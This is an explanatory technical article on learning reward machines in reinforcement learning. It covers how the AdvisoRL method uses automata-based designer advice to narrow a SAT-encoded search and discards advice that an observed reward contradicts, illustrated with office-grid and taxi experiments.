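# Learning a reward function with imperfect human advice, and discarding advice that is wrong

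## What is the agent trying to learn, and what can a designer tell it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Usually nobody tells it the rule that produces the rewards (the reward function), so it has to learn the rule from experience. This can take a very large number of attempts when the task has several stages. A designer who knows something about the rule can speed up learning by telling the agent, but designers often know only parts of the rule or are mistaken. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this situation called AdvisoRL. It uses the advice to narrow the search for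 the reward function and drops any piece of advice that an observed reward contradicts. AdvisoRL builds on earlier work on how to write a reward function as a small machine and how to learn that machine when nobody provides it.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an artificial agent cannot perceive reward in the world unless someone programs a reward function,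 yet that program is normally a black box to the agent, which receives the rewards but not the reasoning behind them.

Q-learning is the standard simple method. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

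The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. If it tries every action in every state infinitely often, the method converges to an optimal policy.

That guarantee holds only if the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Neider and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, with a small chance of slipping, and letters from a to g mark certain places. The agent earns a reward of 100 for going to b, then d, then c. It loses 50 if it reaches c too early, and 10 each time it visits g.

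When the agent steps onto c from the cell next to it, it receives a reward of 100 if it has already been to b and then to d, and −50 if it hasn't. The starting cell, the action and the landing cell are the same in both cases, so a table with one entry for that cell and action can only move towards a value between the two rewards, which is wrong in both cases.

The obvious remedy is to make the history part of the state, but doing this naively makes the table enormous. If the agent records whether it has visited each of the seven marked places, there are already 2^7 = 128 versions of every cell, and the record still leaves out the order of the visits, which the task depends on. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this kind of record as a baseline on four office errands of their own, involving coffee and mail.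 After 200,000 steps, an agent using it had reached only 60% of the best achievable average reward.

### Labels, traces and reward machines

The office task needs much less memory than that. It only requires remembering whether the agent has been to b, and whether it has been to d since.

To exploit this, the agent must detect the events that matter. A label is the set of high-level events, such as "reached b", that the agent senses at one step. On most steps in the office, no such event occurs, so the label is empty. An engineer normally has to hand-code the function that turns raw steps into labels for each environment. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, count this as a limit on the whole approach, since even methods that learn a reward function from experience tend to assume that the labels are already available.

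A trace is the sequence of labels in an episode together with the rewards received at each step. If we leave out the steps where nothing happens, an agent that passes through g and then does the errand correctly produces the labels g, b, d, c and the rewards −10, 0, 0, 100. An agent that goes to b and then straight to c produces the labels b, c and the rewards 0, −50.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs a reward at each step. It has

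- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(v, ℓ) when the machine is in state v and reads label ℓ;
- an output function σ, which gives the reward σ(v, ℓ) for that same step.

The machine for the office has four states, q0 to q3, and starts in q0. The label b moves it from q0 to q1, and d moves it from q1 to q2, each with a reward of 0. From q2, c completes the errand and moves the machine to q3 with a reward of 100. In q0 or q1, c gives a reward of −50. The label g gives −10 in q0, q1 and q2 without changing the state. The state keeps only the parts of the past that affect future rewards, so one of four states replaces the long record of visits.

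Reward machines cannot represent every reward function. A machine with a single state can represent any Markovian reward. For other rewards, Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine can treat two histories differently only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can distinguish them. One such pattern is "first b, then d, with anything in between". A machine cannot represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits, although it can count up to a fixed limit by using one state for each number. Because its outputs are plain numbers, a standard machine also cannot represent a reward that varies at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) is meant to address this limitation.

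### Learning when the machine is known

If the designer gives the agent the office machine, the agent runs it as it moves and treats the pair (grid cell, machine state) as its state. Q-learning works as before, except that the table now has entries Q(s, v, a). When action a takes the agent from (s, v) to (s′, v′) with reward r, the agent adjusts Q(s, v, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, v′, a′).

Knowing the pair restores the Markov property. The reward for a step is σ(v, ℓ), where the label ℓ depends only on the step itself, and the next machine state is δ(v, ℓ). Neither depends on anything else in the past. The table now has separate entries for stepping onto c from the neighbouring cell in state q2 and in state q0, so each can settle at its own value. The convergence guarantee for ordinary Q-learning still applies to the pairs. A grid of 9 by 12 cells, the size Xu and colleagues used for their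 office errands, has 108 cells and therefore only 432 pairs, compared with 13,824 for the record of seven visits.

Knowing the machine also lets the agent use δ and σ to work out what any step would have earned in each of the other machine states. Say it steps onto c in state q0 and loses 50. It can compute that the same step in q2 would have earned 100, and it corrects the entry for q2 as well, so a mistake early in the errand helps it learn how to finish. In the version of the algorithm that Xu and colleagues build on, the agent keeps a separate table for each machine state and updates every table after each step.

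### Learning when nobody supplies the machine

Xu and colleagues do not assume that the agent is given the reward machine. In their algorithm, JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), the agent starts with a hypothesis, a reward machine that it treats as the true one, and does Q-learning on the pairs as above. After each episode, it compares the rewards it received with those the hypothesis predicted. If they differ, the agent stores the trace as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine (the one with the fewest states) that reproduces every reward in the stored traces, and adopts it as the new hypothesis. In the basic version, it also resets its Q-tables.

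In the office example, we again ignore steps on which nothing happens. Suppose the first hypothesis is a one-state machine that gives a reward of 0 for everything. The agent eventually reaches c and receives −50, and the smallest machine that fits has one state and gives −50 for any visit to c. The agent then avoids c except when it moves at random, so it receives 100 only when random moves happen to take it through b, d and c in order.

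Now c has given two different rewards, so the machine needs more than one state. A machine in which b switches to a second state, where c gives 100, fits all the traces so far. But it wrongly predicts 100 for b followed directly by c, so the agent learns to do that and gets −50. The next two-state machine might make d the switch instead, so the agent learns to go to d and then c, and gets −50 again. After that, no two-state machine fits the traces. In such a machine, c would have to give −50 in one state and 100 in the other. Going to b alone or d alone must leave the machine in the −50 state, so b followed by d would leave it there too, and the errand could never give 100. The search moves on to three states, where it will make more wrong guesses.

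The agent must choose the smallest machine that fits its stored traces because otherwise it could always build one with a separate branch for each trace, which would fit the past perfectly and predict nothing. This rule also lets Xu and colleagues prove that the agent eventually stops changing its hypothesis. The true machine fits every stored trace, so the smallest fitting machine is never larger than the true one. There are only finitely many machines up to that size, and a hypothesis never returns once a counterexample has refuted it, so the agent must eventually reach one that no attainable episode contradicts. Ordinary Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy.

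The theorem requires very long episodes. The sufficient length is 2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For 108 cells and the four-state office machine, this is about 3 × 10^33 steps per episode. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 in their office experiments. Finding the smallest machine is also hard, because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They instead used a faster heuristic that merges states where it can. It does not always find the smallest machine, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Still, the agent reached the optimal policy on the office errands within 150,000 steps.

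There are also tasks for which the smallest machine is the wrong one to look for. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a building where pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. A machine that outputs 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward correctly, but it is useless as a memory because it doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has already checked. The office grid doesn't have this problem because the agent always knows which cell it is in, and nothing else in the environment changes.

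Neider and colleagues say that a method that has to infer the machine necessarily converges more slowly than one that starts with it. They state this without measuring it, but the office example makes the reasons fairly clear. The agent must first complete the full errand by luck, then spend episodes learning to do well under each wrong hypothesis before it can refute it, and then relearn much of what it knew. Updating every machine state at once can even backfire here, because the agent computes the imagined rewards from a hypothesis that may be false, and the error spreads to every Q-table. Xu and colleagues reduce these delays by collecting counterexamples in batches and by carrying Q-tables over between machine states that behave identically, but neither measure helps the agent reach the first reward of 100 any sooner.

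### Between full knowledge and none

Research on reward machines thus began with agents that knew the whole reward function and moved on to agents that knew nothing about it. Neider and colleagues consider the first assumption too optimistic and the second too pessimistic, since an engineer usually has some high-level idea of what the task rewards. They don't survey any engineers, but the claim is easy to accept, because whoever decided that the agent should sense arrivals at b, c and d already had a view about what the reward might depend on. The advice doesn't have to come from a person. Parac and Ardon have a language model write the whole reward machine from a plain-English description of the task, and that machine can be wrong too.

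*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys work on human advice. In much of this work, a teacher advises the agent about its actions, either by telling it what to do next or by judging what it has just done. When the advice is about the reward, a designer tells the agent which sequences of events could earn reward, and the agent must still learn how to bring them about.

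A designer can give such advice as extra numerical rewards (shaping rewards), or, as in AdvisoRL, as small automata that sort label sequences into those that may earn a positive reward and those that cannot. An example of the second form is "the agent cannot earn a positive reward until it has been to b". This is true for the office but partial, because it leaves out that d matters and that the reward is at c.

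Suppose instead that three colleagues each give one piece of advice. The first says there is no reward before a visit to b, the second says the same about d, and the third says the same about c. This advice is fragmented. Each piece is correct, and together they cover every stop on the errand, but they don't fix the order. Going to d, then b, then c satisfies all three and loses 50.

Incorrect advice rules out a reward that the agent can actually earn. A designer might believe that the errand starts at g, and tell the agent that it earns no reward until it has been there. In fact, visiting b, d and c in that order without g earns the full 100, and the detour only loses the agent 10. The false statement has the same form as the true one about b, so the agent can discover the error only by completing the errand without visiting g and receiving a reward that the advice had ruled out.

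## How does advice narrow the search for the reward function?

AdvisoRL runs the same loop as JIRP, except that when the agent looks for a new hypothesis, it considers only machines that also agree with the designer's advice. Neider and colleagues therefore need an exact definition of "agree" and a way to find the smallest such machine without trying every machine.

### What an advice automaton rules out

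The designer writes each piece of advice as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). Like a reward machine, a DFA has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and label. The designer marks some of the states as accepting, and the DFA outputs no rewards. It accepts a label sequence if the full sequence takes it from the starting state to an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it.

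An automaton for the advice "the agent cannot earn a positive reward until it has been to b" needs two states. It starts in p0, which is not accepting, and stays there until it reads b. Then it moves to p1, which is accepting, and never leaves. Its short name is "eventually b".

An advice automaton D is compatible with a reward machine A if the following holds for every non-empty label sequence ℓ1 … ℓk, where r1 … rk are the rewards that A gives along the way:

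if rk > 0, then D accepts ℓ1 … ℓk.

The condition mentions only the reward at the last step, but it applies to every sequence, including the beginnings of longer ones, so it covers every step of every episode. The office machine gives a positive reward only when it reads c in state q2, which it can reach only after b. "Eventually b" is therefore compatible, because it accepts every sequence that ends in a positive reward. "Eventually g" is incompatible, because its automaton rejects the sequence b, d, c, which earns 100.

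Under this condition, a rejected sequence cannot end in a positive reward, but an accepted one may end in any reward. Accepting too many sequences therefore never makes advice wrong, only less useful. An automaton that accepts every sequence is compatible with every reward machine, so it does not narrow the search. Rejecting more sequences excludes more machines but gives the designer more chances to be mistaken. The most informative correct advice accepts exactly the sequences that end in a positive reward.

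Neider and colleagues do not go this far in their experiments. Their automata all have the form "eventually this label, then eventually that one", and once such an automaton reaches its last state, it accepts whatever follows. "Eventually b, then d, then c" describes the entire office errand, but it also allows a machine that keeps giving a reward of 100 at every step after the errand is over. It does not constrain the rewards for reaching c too early or walking over g either, since those are negative. No automaton of this kind can require a reward, so a designer who is certain that b, d, c earns one can only permit it. Neider and colleagues list advice that requires a positive reward as future work.

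The definition of compatibility above is too strict when some label sequences cannot occur. Suppose the walls of the office forced the agent to cross e on its way to d. The advice "eventually e" would then do no harm, because no episode could earn 100 without a visit to e. It would still be incompatible with the office machine under that definition, because the machine gives 100 for b, d, c, a sequence the agent could not produce. In such environments, Neider and colleagues therefore restrict compatibility to the sequences that the agent can produce.

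### Why automata?

Neider and colleagues chose DFAs partly because engineers already know them. A designer also doesn't have to draw the automaton by hand, because standard procedures produce one from a regular expression or a temporal logic formula. Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Its operator F means "now or later", so "eventually b" is F b, and "b, later d, later c" is F(b ∧ F(d ∧ F c)).

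Neider and colleagues' statement that linear temporal logic translates into DFAs needs a qualification, because the original logic describes runs that never end. No finite episode can show whether "the agent returns to b infinitely often" is true, for example. *DeepDFA* (2026) uses a version of the logic for finite traces, in which every formula has an equivalent DFA. *Skill Machines* (2022) lists two fragments of the original logic that convert to finite-state machines: safe formulas, where any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and co-safe formulas, where any success shows up after finitely many steps.

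The resulting automaton can be very large. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) states that the DFA for a finite-trace formula can be double-exponential in the size of the formula, but is at most single-exponential for a variant that looks only backwards in time. This variant suits advice well, because a statement about when reward is possible describes what the agent has already done. Size doesn't matter for the advice in AdvisoRL's experiments, where a chain of k labels needs only k + 1 states, but it would matter for long formulas, because every state adds work to the search.

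The other reason for using a DFA is that it contains no numbers. Neider and colleagues say that people find it easier to suggest what must not be done than to give an exact value. They offer no evidence for this, but it fits the office example, where someone who knows that the errand begins at b may not know whether completing it is worth 10 or 100.

The same automaton can also define a whole reward function, which is a much stronger claim than advice. *Skill Machines* describes a conversion that gives a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on all others. Converted this way, F b is a task whose goal is to reach b. As advice, F b only rules out a positive reward before b, so it also holds for an errand that visits b and then ends at c.

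The advice so far concerns only positive rewards. For negative rewards, Neider and colleagues suggest a separate type of automaton but do not develop the idea. By analogy, it would have to accept every sequence that may end in a negative reward. In the office, an automaton that accepts the sequences ending in c or g would be correct, and the agent could infer from it that stepping onto b or d never brings a negative reward. If the designer supplied automata of both types and both rejected a sequence, the reward at its end would have to be 0.

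### Several automata instead of one

AdvisoRL takes a set of automata, and the reward machine must be compatible with each of them. The three colleagues who each know one stop of the errand can therefore submit "eventually b", "eventually d" and "eventually c" separately. A single automaton that accepts a sequence only when all three accept it would allow the same reward machines.

The combined automaton is larger, though, because it has to track the state of every piece at once. Three two-state pieces can need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and ten can need 1,024, compared with 20 in total if the ten are kept separate. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) covers the opposite approach, inferring a group of DFAs that together fit a set of accepted and rejected examples.

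Keeping each piece of advice in a separate automaton matters most when one piece may be wrong. Suppose a fourth colleague adds the mistaken advice "eventually g", and the agent then earns 100 without visiting g. If all four pieces are combined in one automaton, this is evidence against that automaton, and discarding it also loses the three correct statements about b, d and c. If the automata are separate, the agent discards only the one about g.

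A chain such as "eventually b, then d, then c" is a single automaton, so one mistake about the order can make the learner discard all of it. The designer can guard against this by also submitting "eventually b", "eventually d" and "eventually c" separately. These add nothing while the chain is in use, because they accept every sequence that the chain accepts, but they remain if a reward contradicts the chain and the learner discards it. They make the formula for the search described next somewhat longer.

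### Writing the search as a formula

The agent needs the smallest machine that is consistent with the stored traces and compatible with every advice automaton still in use. Like Xu and colleagues before them, Neider and colleagues express the existence of such a machine with n states as a formula of propositional logic, which consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A program called a SAT solver either finds values that make the formula true, from which the agent reads off the machine, or proves that there are none. The agent tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, until the formula has a solution.

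Some of the variables describe the machine itself:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from state p to state q when it reads label ℓ.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine gives reward r when it reads ℓ in state p. The possible rewards are the ones that occur in the stored traces.

The first constraints make the machine deterministic. For every state p and label ℓ, exactly one of the variables d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one of the variables o(p, ℓ, r) must be true. A label is a set of events, so the seven letters of the office give 2^7 = 128 possible labels. The formula has to cover all of them, even though only eight occur in the office (the seven single letters and the empty label).

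The next group makes the machine reproduce the stored rewards. For each beginning λ of a stored trace and each state q, the variable x(λ, q) stands for "after reading λ, the machine is in q". The constraints are:

- Before the first label, the machine is in its initial state and in no other.
- If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) is true, where λℓ is λ followed by ℓ.
- If x(λ, p) is true, and the agent received reward r for the label ℓ that came next, then o(p, ℓ, r) is true.

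Compatibility is harder to express, because it concerns infinitely many label sequences, nearly all of which the agent has never produced. Neider and colleagues solve this by following the machine and the advice automaton side by side. The variable y(q, q′) stands for "some label sequence takes the machine to q and the automaton to q′". However many sequences there are, there are only as many such pairs as the number of machine states times the number of automaton states. The constraints are:

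- y is true for the pair of starting states.
- If y(p, p′) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, and the automaton moves from p′ to q′ on ℓ, then y(q, q′) is true.
- If y(p, p′) is true, and ℓ takes the automaton from p′ to a state that is not accepting, then o(p, ℓ, r) is false for every positive r.

The last line applies the advice. If the machine can be in p while the automaton is in p′, and the next label leads to rejection, the machine must not give a positive reward for that label. Each automaton has its own y variables and its own copy of these constraints, and the complete formula joins everything with "and".

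The constraints force y to be true for every pair that can occur, but they don't force it to be false for the others. This does no harm, because a true y can only forbid rewards. If a suitable machine exists, the solver can always leave y false for those other pairs.

Neider and colleagues state the correctness of this construction as Theorem 1. It assumes that none of the advice contradicts a stored trace, and it has two parts:

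- If some values satisfy the formula for n, the machine that they describe is consistent with every stored trace and compatible with every advice automaton.
- If there is a machine with n states that is consistent and compatible, then the formula for n has a solution.

The first part means the agent never adopts an unsuitable machine, and the second means it never passes over a suitable one. Together they guarantee that the first n with a solution is the smallest possible size.

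*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof and applies the same encoding to automata written by a language model. To establish consistency, the proof goes through each stored trace one label at a time and shows that the x variables follow the machine's actual path, so its outputs are the stored rewards. To establish compatibility, it shows in the same way that y is true for every pair of states that the machine and the automaton can reach together. Suppose the machine gave a positive reward at the end of a rejected sequence. Just before the last label, the two were in some pair (p, p′) with y(p, p′) true, and the label led the automaton to a state that is not accepting. The last constraint forbids a positive reward there, which is a contradiction. The other half of the theorem is easier, because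 a suitable machine directly supplies the values for all the variables.

The assumption about contradictions is essential. If the advice rejects a sequence that has earned a positive reward, no machine of any size can fit both the advice and the reward, and the agent would try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a similar danger. If an agent is mistaken about which labels it has seen, there may be no machine that matches the rewards, and the search can build arbitrarily large ones. AdvisoRL avoids this by removing contradicted advice before each search. Neider and colleagues write the check for the last reward of a stored trace, which is enough if the episode ends when the reward arrives. If the episode continues, the agent also has to check every prefix of the trace.

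When some label sequences cannot occur in the environment, the formula must track the machine, the automaton, and a model of which labels the environment allows next together. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues show that the formula then grows in proportion to the number of environment states, which would be 108 for a 9-by-12 grid. This version also requires knowledge of which moves are possible from each cell. Q-learning works without that knowledge, so someone would have to supply it or the agent would have to learn it.

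An alternative is to leave the advice out of the formula at first. Ulyantsev, Buzhinsky and Shalyto (2016), in *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties*, look for the smallest machine that fits a set of test scenarios and a temporal logic specification. They enforce the specification by prohibiting behaviours that violate it, called counterexamples, and the best of their four methods calls a SAT solver repeatedly. AdvisoRL does not need repeated repair because its advice is given as a finite automaton, which the y variables can express all at once.

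### A search small enough to count

We can count how many machines the advice excludes in a simplified version of the office, where the only labels are b, c and d and the only rewards are 0 and 100. The errand is still b, then d, then c, but reaching c too early now earns 0 instead of -50.

To specify a machine with n states, we choose a next state and a reward for every combination of state and label. There are n × |R| choices for each combination, where |R| is the number of possible rewards, and n × |labels| combinations. The number of machines is therefore

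(n · |R|)^(n · |labels|).

For one state this is 2^3 = 8, for two states 4^6 = 4,096, and for three states 6^9, about ten million. The formula counts machines separately even if they differ only in their state names.

Now the agent completes the errand once by luck and stores the trace b, d, c with rewards 0, 0, 100. Only one of the eight one-state machines reproduces these rewards. It gives 100 for every visit to c and 0 for everything else. Without advice, the agent adopts this machine because it is the smallest that fits the trace.

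With the advice "eventually b", the formula for n = 1 has no solution. The stored trace requires o(q0, c, 100) to be true, because the machine has no other state in which to read c. But the advice requires it to be false, because y is true for the pair of starting states (q0, p0), and reading c there leaves the automaton in p0, which is not accepting. A one-state machine that fits the trace would give a reward of 100 for going straight to c, which the advice rules out. The agent therefore moves on to two states, where the formula has 36 variables.

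The table shows how many machines remain as the agent takes more into account. The last column includes a further piece of advice, "eventually d".

| States | All machines | Fit the trace | Also fit "eventually b" | Also fit "eventually d" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10,077,696 | 1,259,712 | 18,144 | 864 |

The advice "eventually b" alone leaves eight two-state machines. In all of them, c and d do nothing in the initial state, b leads to the other state, and c earns 100 there. They differ only in what happens when the agent visits b again, and in whether the machine returns to its initial state after c. Whichever one the solver finds, the agent now believes that the task is "b, then c".

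That is still wrong, because it leaves out d. But the agent needs only one more counterexample to reject all eight machines, because each of them gives 100 for b followed directly by c, and the agent will try that and receive 0. Without advice, an agent that makes each mistake in a separate short episode needs three more counterexamples to rule out every two-state machine. It has to receive 0 for going to c alone, to b and then c, and to d and then c. The advice replaces two of those failures. It also covers longer sequences that the agent might never try, such as d, d, c, so it leaves only eight machines, whereas the observed failure at c alone would leave 128.

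If the agent also has the advice "eventually d", no two-state machine fits, and it moves to three states right after its first success. All 864 remaining three-state machines give a reward of 100 for b, d, c and nothing for d, b, c. The order comes from the preference for small machines, since neither piece of advice contains information about it. A machine that rewarded b and d in either order would need four states to distinguish neither visited, only b, only d, and both. In the office, this preference happens to give the right answer. If the true task allowed either order, the same trace and advice would lead to the same three-state hypothesis, and the agent would remain wrong until it tried d, b, c.

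Designers can also add knowledge about the machine's structure. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses a similar SAT encoding with an optional "non-stuttering" condition, under which a label that has just moved the machine into a state cannot move it out again. In the reduced office, this condition would prevent a second visit to b from undoing the first, and would cut the eight two-state machines to four. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also includes a constraint for any prior knowledge about the machine. Such conditions require the designer to think about states and transitions, whereas an advice automaton refers only to events and when they can earn reward.

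### Why the agent looks for the smallest machine

The agent prefers small machines, even though the first few it finds are wrong. In *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015) prove, in general, that preferring simple hypotheses makes learning finish. This justification doesn't depend on simple hypotheses being more likely to be true, and they call the wider appeal of Occam's razor, as a principle for generalising from examples, debatable.

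The reasoning is the same as for JIRP, where the size of the true machine limits how many wrong hypotheses the learner can propose before a correct one. Löding and colleagues show that this reasoning holds for any learner that receives a counterexample to each wrong hypothesis and always proposes a smallest hypothesis that fits the counterexamples so far, as long as only finitely many hypotheses are smaller than any given one.

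Advice rules out some machines, so the smallest one left may be larger than before but never smaller. In the reduced office, the first hypothesis after the lucky success had one state without advice, two with "eventually b" and three with both pieces of advice. Correct advice never rules out the true machine, so the smallest candidate never has more states than that machine. In this example the true machine has four states, the last of which records that the errand is finished. Correct advice therefore lets the agent skip small wrong machines that it would otherwise have to adopt, act on and refute.

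Löding and colleagues also require that the feedback never eliminates a correct hypothesis. The stored traces meet this requirement because they contain rewards that the agent received. Advice can violate it if a designer wrongly rules out a sequence that earns a positive reward. This eliminates every machine that predicts all the rewards correctly, including the true one. The agent can then converge only if it eventually earns that reward and drops the advice.

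## How much does correct but incomplete advice speed up learning?

Neider and colleagues measured the speedup in their office grid, using a longer task than in their running example: the agent must go to b, then d, back to b, and finally g. They write {bd} for the single automaton "eventually b, then d", and {b, d, g} for three separate automata, one for each place. They tested eight sets of advice: none, {b}, {d}, {g}, {b, d, g}, {bd}, {bdb} and {bdbg}. All the advice is correct, but only {bdbg} describes the whole task.

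### The office errand

They ran AdvisoRL 30 times with each set. Without advice, AdvisoRL is the same as JIRP with a SAT solver. The table shows the median number of training steps before the agent reached the optimal policy, the median total time spent searching for reward machines, and the mean number of searches.

| Advice | Training steps | Search time (seconds) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
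| None | 454,500 | 149.0 | 6.1 |
| {b} | 307,500 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| {bd} | 189,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| {bdb} | 144,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| {bdbg} | 142,500 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Telling the agent only that the errand includes b saves about a third of the training steps. Naming the first two stops in order saves 58%, and describing the whole errand saves 69%.

The total search time falls much further, by a factor of about 300. The agent searches less often, and each search is faster, taking a quarter of a second with {bdbg} compared with about 24 seconds without advice. This is probably in part because the formula has fewer stored traces to fit. With {bd} or anything more detailed, however, the search time is negligible compared with the time spent simulating the office. For a real robot moving through a building, the threefold saving in steps would matter far more than the 300-fold saving in search time.

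The last label in {bdbg} adds almost nothing because of how the search works. Suppose the agent's first success is an episode in which it visits only b, d, b and g. Without advice, the smallest machine that fits has one state. As in the reduced office, advice forces the search to use more states: two with {b}, three with {bd} and four with {bdb}. Four states are enough for the true errand if the episode ends when the errand is done. Adding g to the advice doesn't raise the number of states and only rules out machines in which some other label also earns a reward after b, d and b.

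The agent needed 142,500 steps even when the advice described the whole errand. The advice only rules out rewards, so it gives the agent no reason to try b, d, b and g. The agent still has to complete the errand once by exploring and then learn the routes.

Neider and colleagues also compared AdvisoRL with two methods that do not learn a reward machine. One was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level controller chooses the next place to visit and neural networks learn how to get there. The other was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a Q-table. Its input was the agent's current cell and the last 200 labels. They report that AdvisoRL outperformed both methods, but neither had the advice. They also note that the hierarchical method may never find an optimal policy, even with the true reward machine. Comparing AdvisoRL's runs with and without advice is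 therefore a better way to measure what the advice contributes.

### Naming only the last stop

The advice {g} is an exception to the pattern. With it, the agent needed fewer training steps than without advice but spent more time searching for reward machines. Neider and colleagues suggest that naming the end goal without the steps before it may be counterproductive. They observed that the agent stored many traces in these runs, and every stored trace makes the formula longer.

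The one-state machine that gives a reward for every visit to g is compatible with "eventually g", because it never gives a reward before the agent has visited g. So the advice doesn't force the search to include a state for b or d, and the agent has to learn about both from failed episodes. This explains why {g} helps less than {b}, but not why the search takes longer with {g} than with no advice.

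Neider and colleagues plot the results for {d}, {g} and {b, d, g} but give no exact figures. The missing figures matter for {b, d, g} because it is the only test of correct advice given in separate pieces. By the counting above, {b, d, g} should force three states after a clean first success, as many as {bd}.

### When the smallest machine is useless

The second experiment shows a different benefit of advice. A taxi drives around a grid with walls and four boarding locations, A to D. It starts in a random cell away from those locations, and a passenger always waits at A. The task is to bring the passenger to B. The taxi can move in four directions and pick up or drop off the passenger. The agent can see which cell the taxi is in but not whether the passenger is on board.

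The labels give some information about the passenger. When the taxi stands on an empty boarding location, the agent senses a, b, c or d, depending on which one it is. If the passenger is standing there too, it senses e, f, g or h instead. A successful trip therefore produces four labels in order:

- The taxi reaches A, where the passenger is waiting (e).
- It picks up the passenger, so A is now empty (a).
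- It reaches B, which is empty because the passenger is still in the taxi (b).
- It drops the passenger off at B (f).

Only a successful trip produces f, so without advice the agent infers a machine that gives a reward of 1 for f and 0 for everything else. This machine has only one state besides the state for the finished trip. It predicts every reward correctly, so the agent never finds a counterexample and never searches again.

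But this machine, like the smallest one in the cookie building, is useless as a memory. In a cell between A and B, the taxi should head for A if it is empty and for B if the passenger is on board, but the agent's table has only one set of entries for both cases. The agent never found a better machine in the runs without advice.

The advice {a} solves this. It rules out a reward before the label a, so the machine needs another state, which it enters when it reads a. The taxi can produce a only after picking up the passenger, so this state records that the pickup has happened. Every cell now has separate entries for before and after the pickup, and the agent reaches the optimal reward.

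Of the five sets of advice tested, only {a} and {eabf} achieved this. Neider and colleagues explain why {a} works, and the meanings of the labels suggest why {b}, {e} and {f} don't. The one-state machine already satisfies {f}. With {e}, the machine changes state when the taxi reaches the passenger, so at A the agent cannot tell whether to pick up the passenger or drive off. With {b}, the machine changes state when the taxi reaches an empty B, which can also happen before the pickup. All three are correct, but none makes the machine record whether the taxi has picked up the passenger.

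The success of {a} also depends on the strict definition of compatibility, which also covers label sequences that cannot occur. The one-state machine violates the advice only because it would give a reward for f without an earlier a, and no taxi can produce that sequence. If compatibility covered only possible sequences, {a} would not rule anything out here.

The failure without advice is consistent with the convergence theorem, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The taxi violates this assumption because the result of dropping off at B also depends on the hidden passenger. The agent found a machine that predicts every reward, as the theorem guarantees, but Q-learning then failed using the pairs of cell and machine state. If the agent could see whether the passenger was on board, ordinary Q-learning would be enough.

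### Learning what the rewards do not reveal

The taxi needs to remember something that affects what its actions do, but a reward machine only has to record what affects the rewards. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, learn a second machine for this purpose. Their transition machine reads labels like a reward machine, but it predicts what the agent will observe next. When the taxi attempts a drop-off at an empty B, sometimes the passenger ends up there and sometimes nothing changes. A machine with one state cannot predict both outcomes, so the search has to add a state even though the rewards don't require it.

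The agent first learns the smallest transition machine from recorded traces. It then adds that machine's state to every observation and learns the smallest reward machine from the result. To learn each machine, it builds a tree containing every recorded label sequence and merges states unless the traces show that they give different outputs. Finally, it runs Q-learning on its observations and the states of both machines.

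On a 3-by-3 grid, the method took 1.3 seconds, compared with 5.3 and 104 seconds for two earlier methods. On a 5-by-5 grid it took 56 seconds, and both earlier methods ran out of time. On a 25-by-25 grid, with 1,000 traces, it found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. When Wu and colleagues left out the step that adds the transition machine's state to the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 states. With the two small machines, the agent learned the optimal policy.

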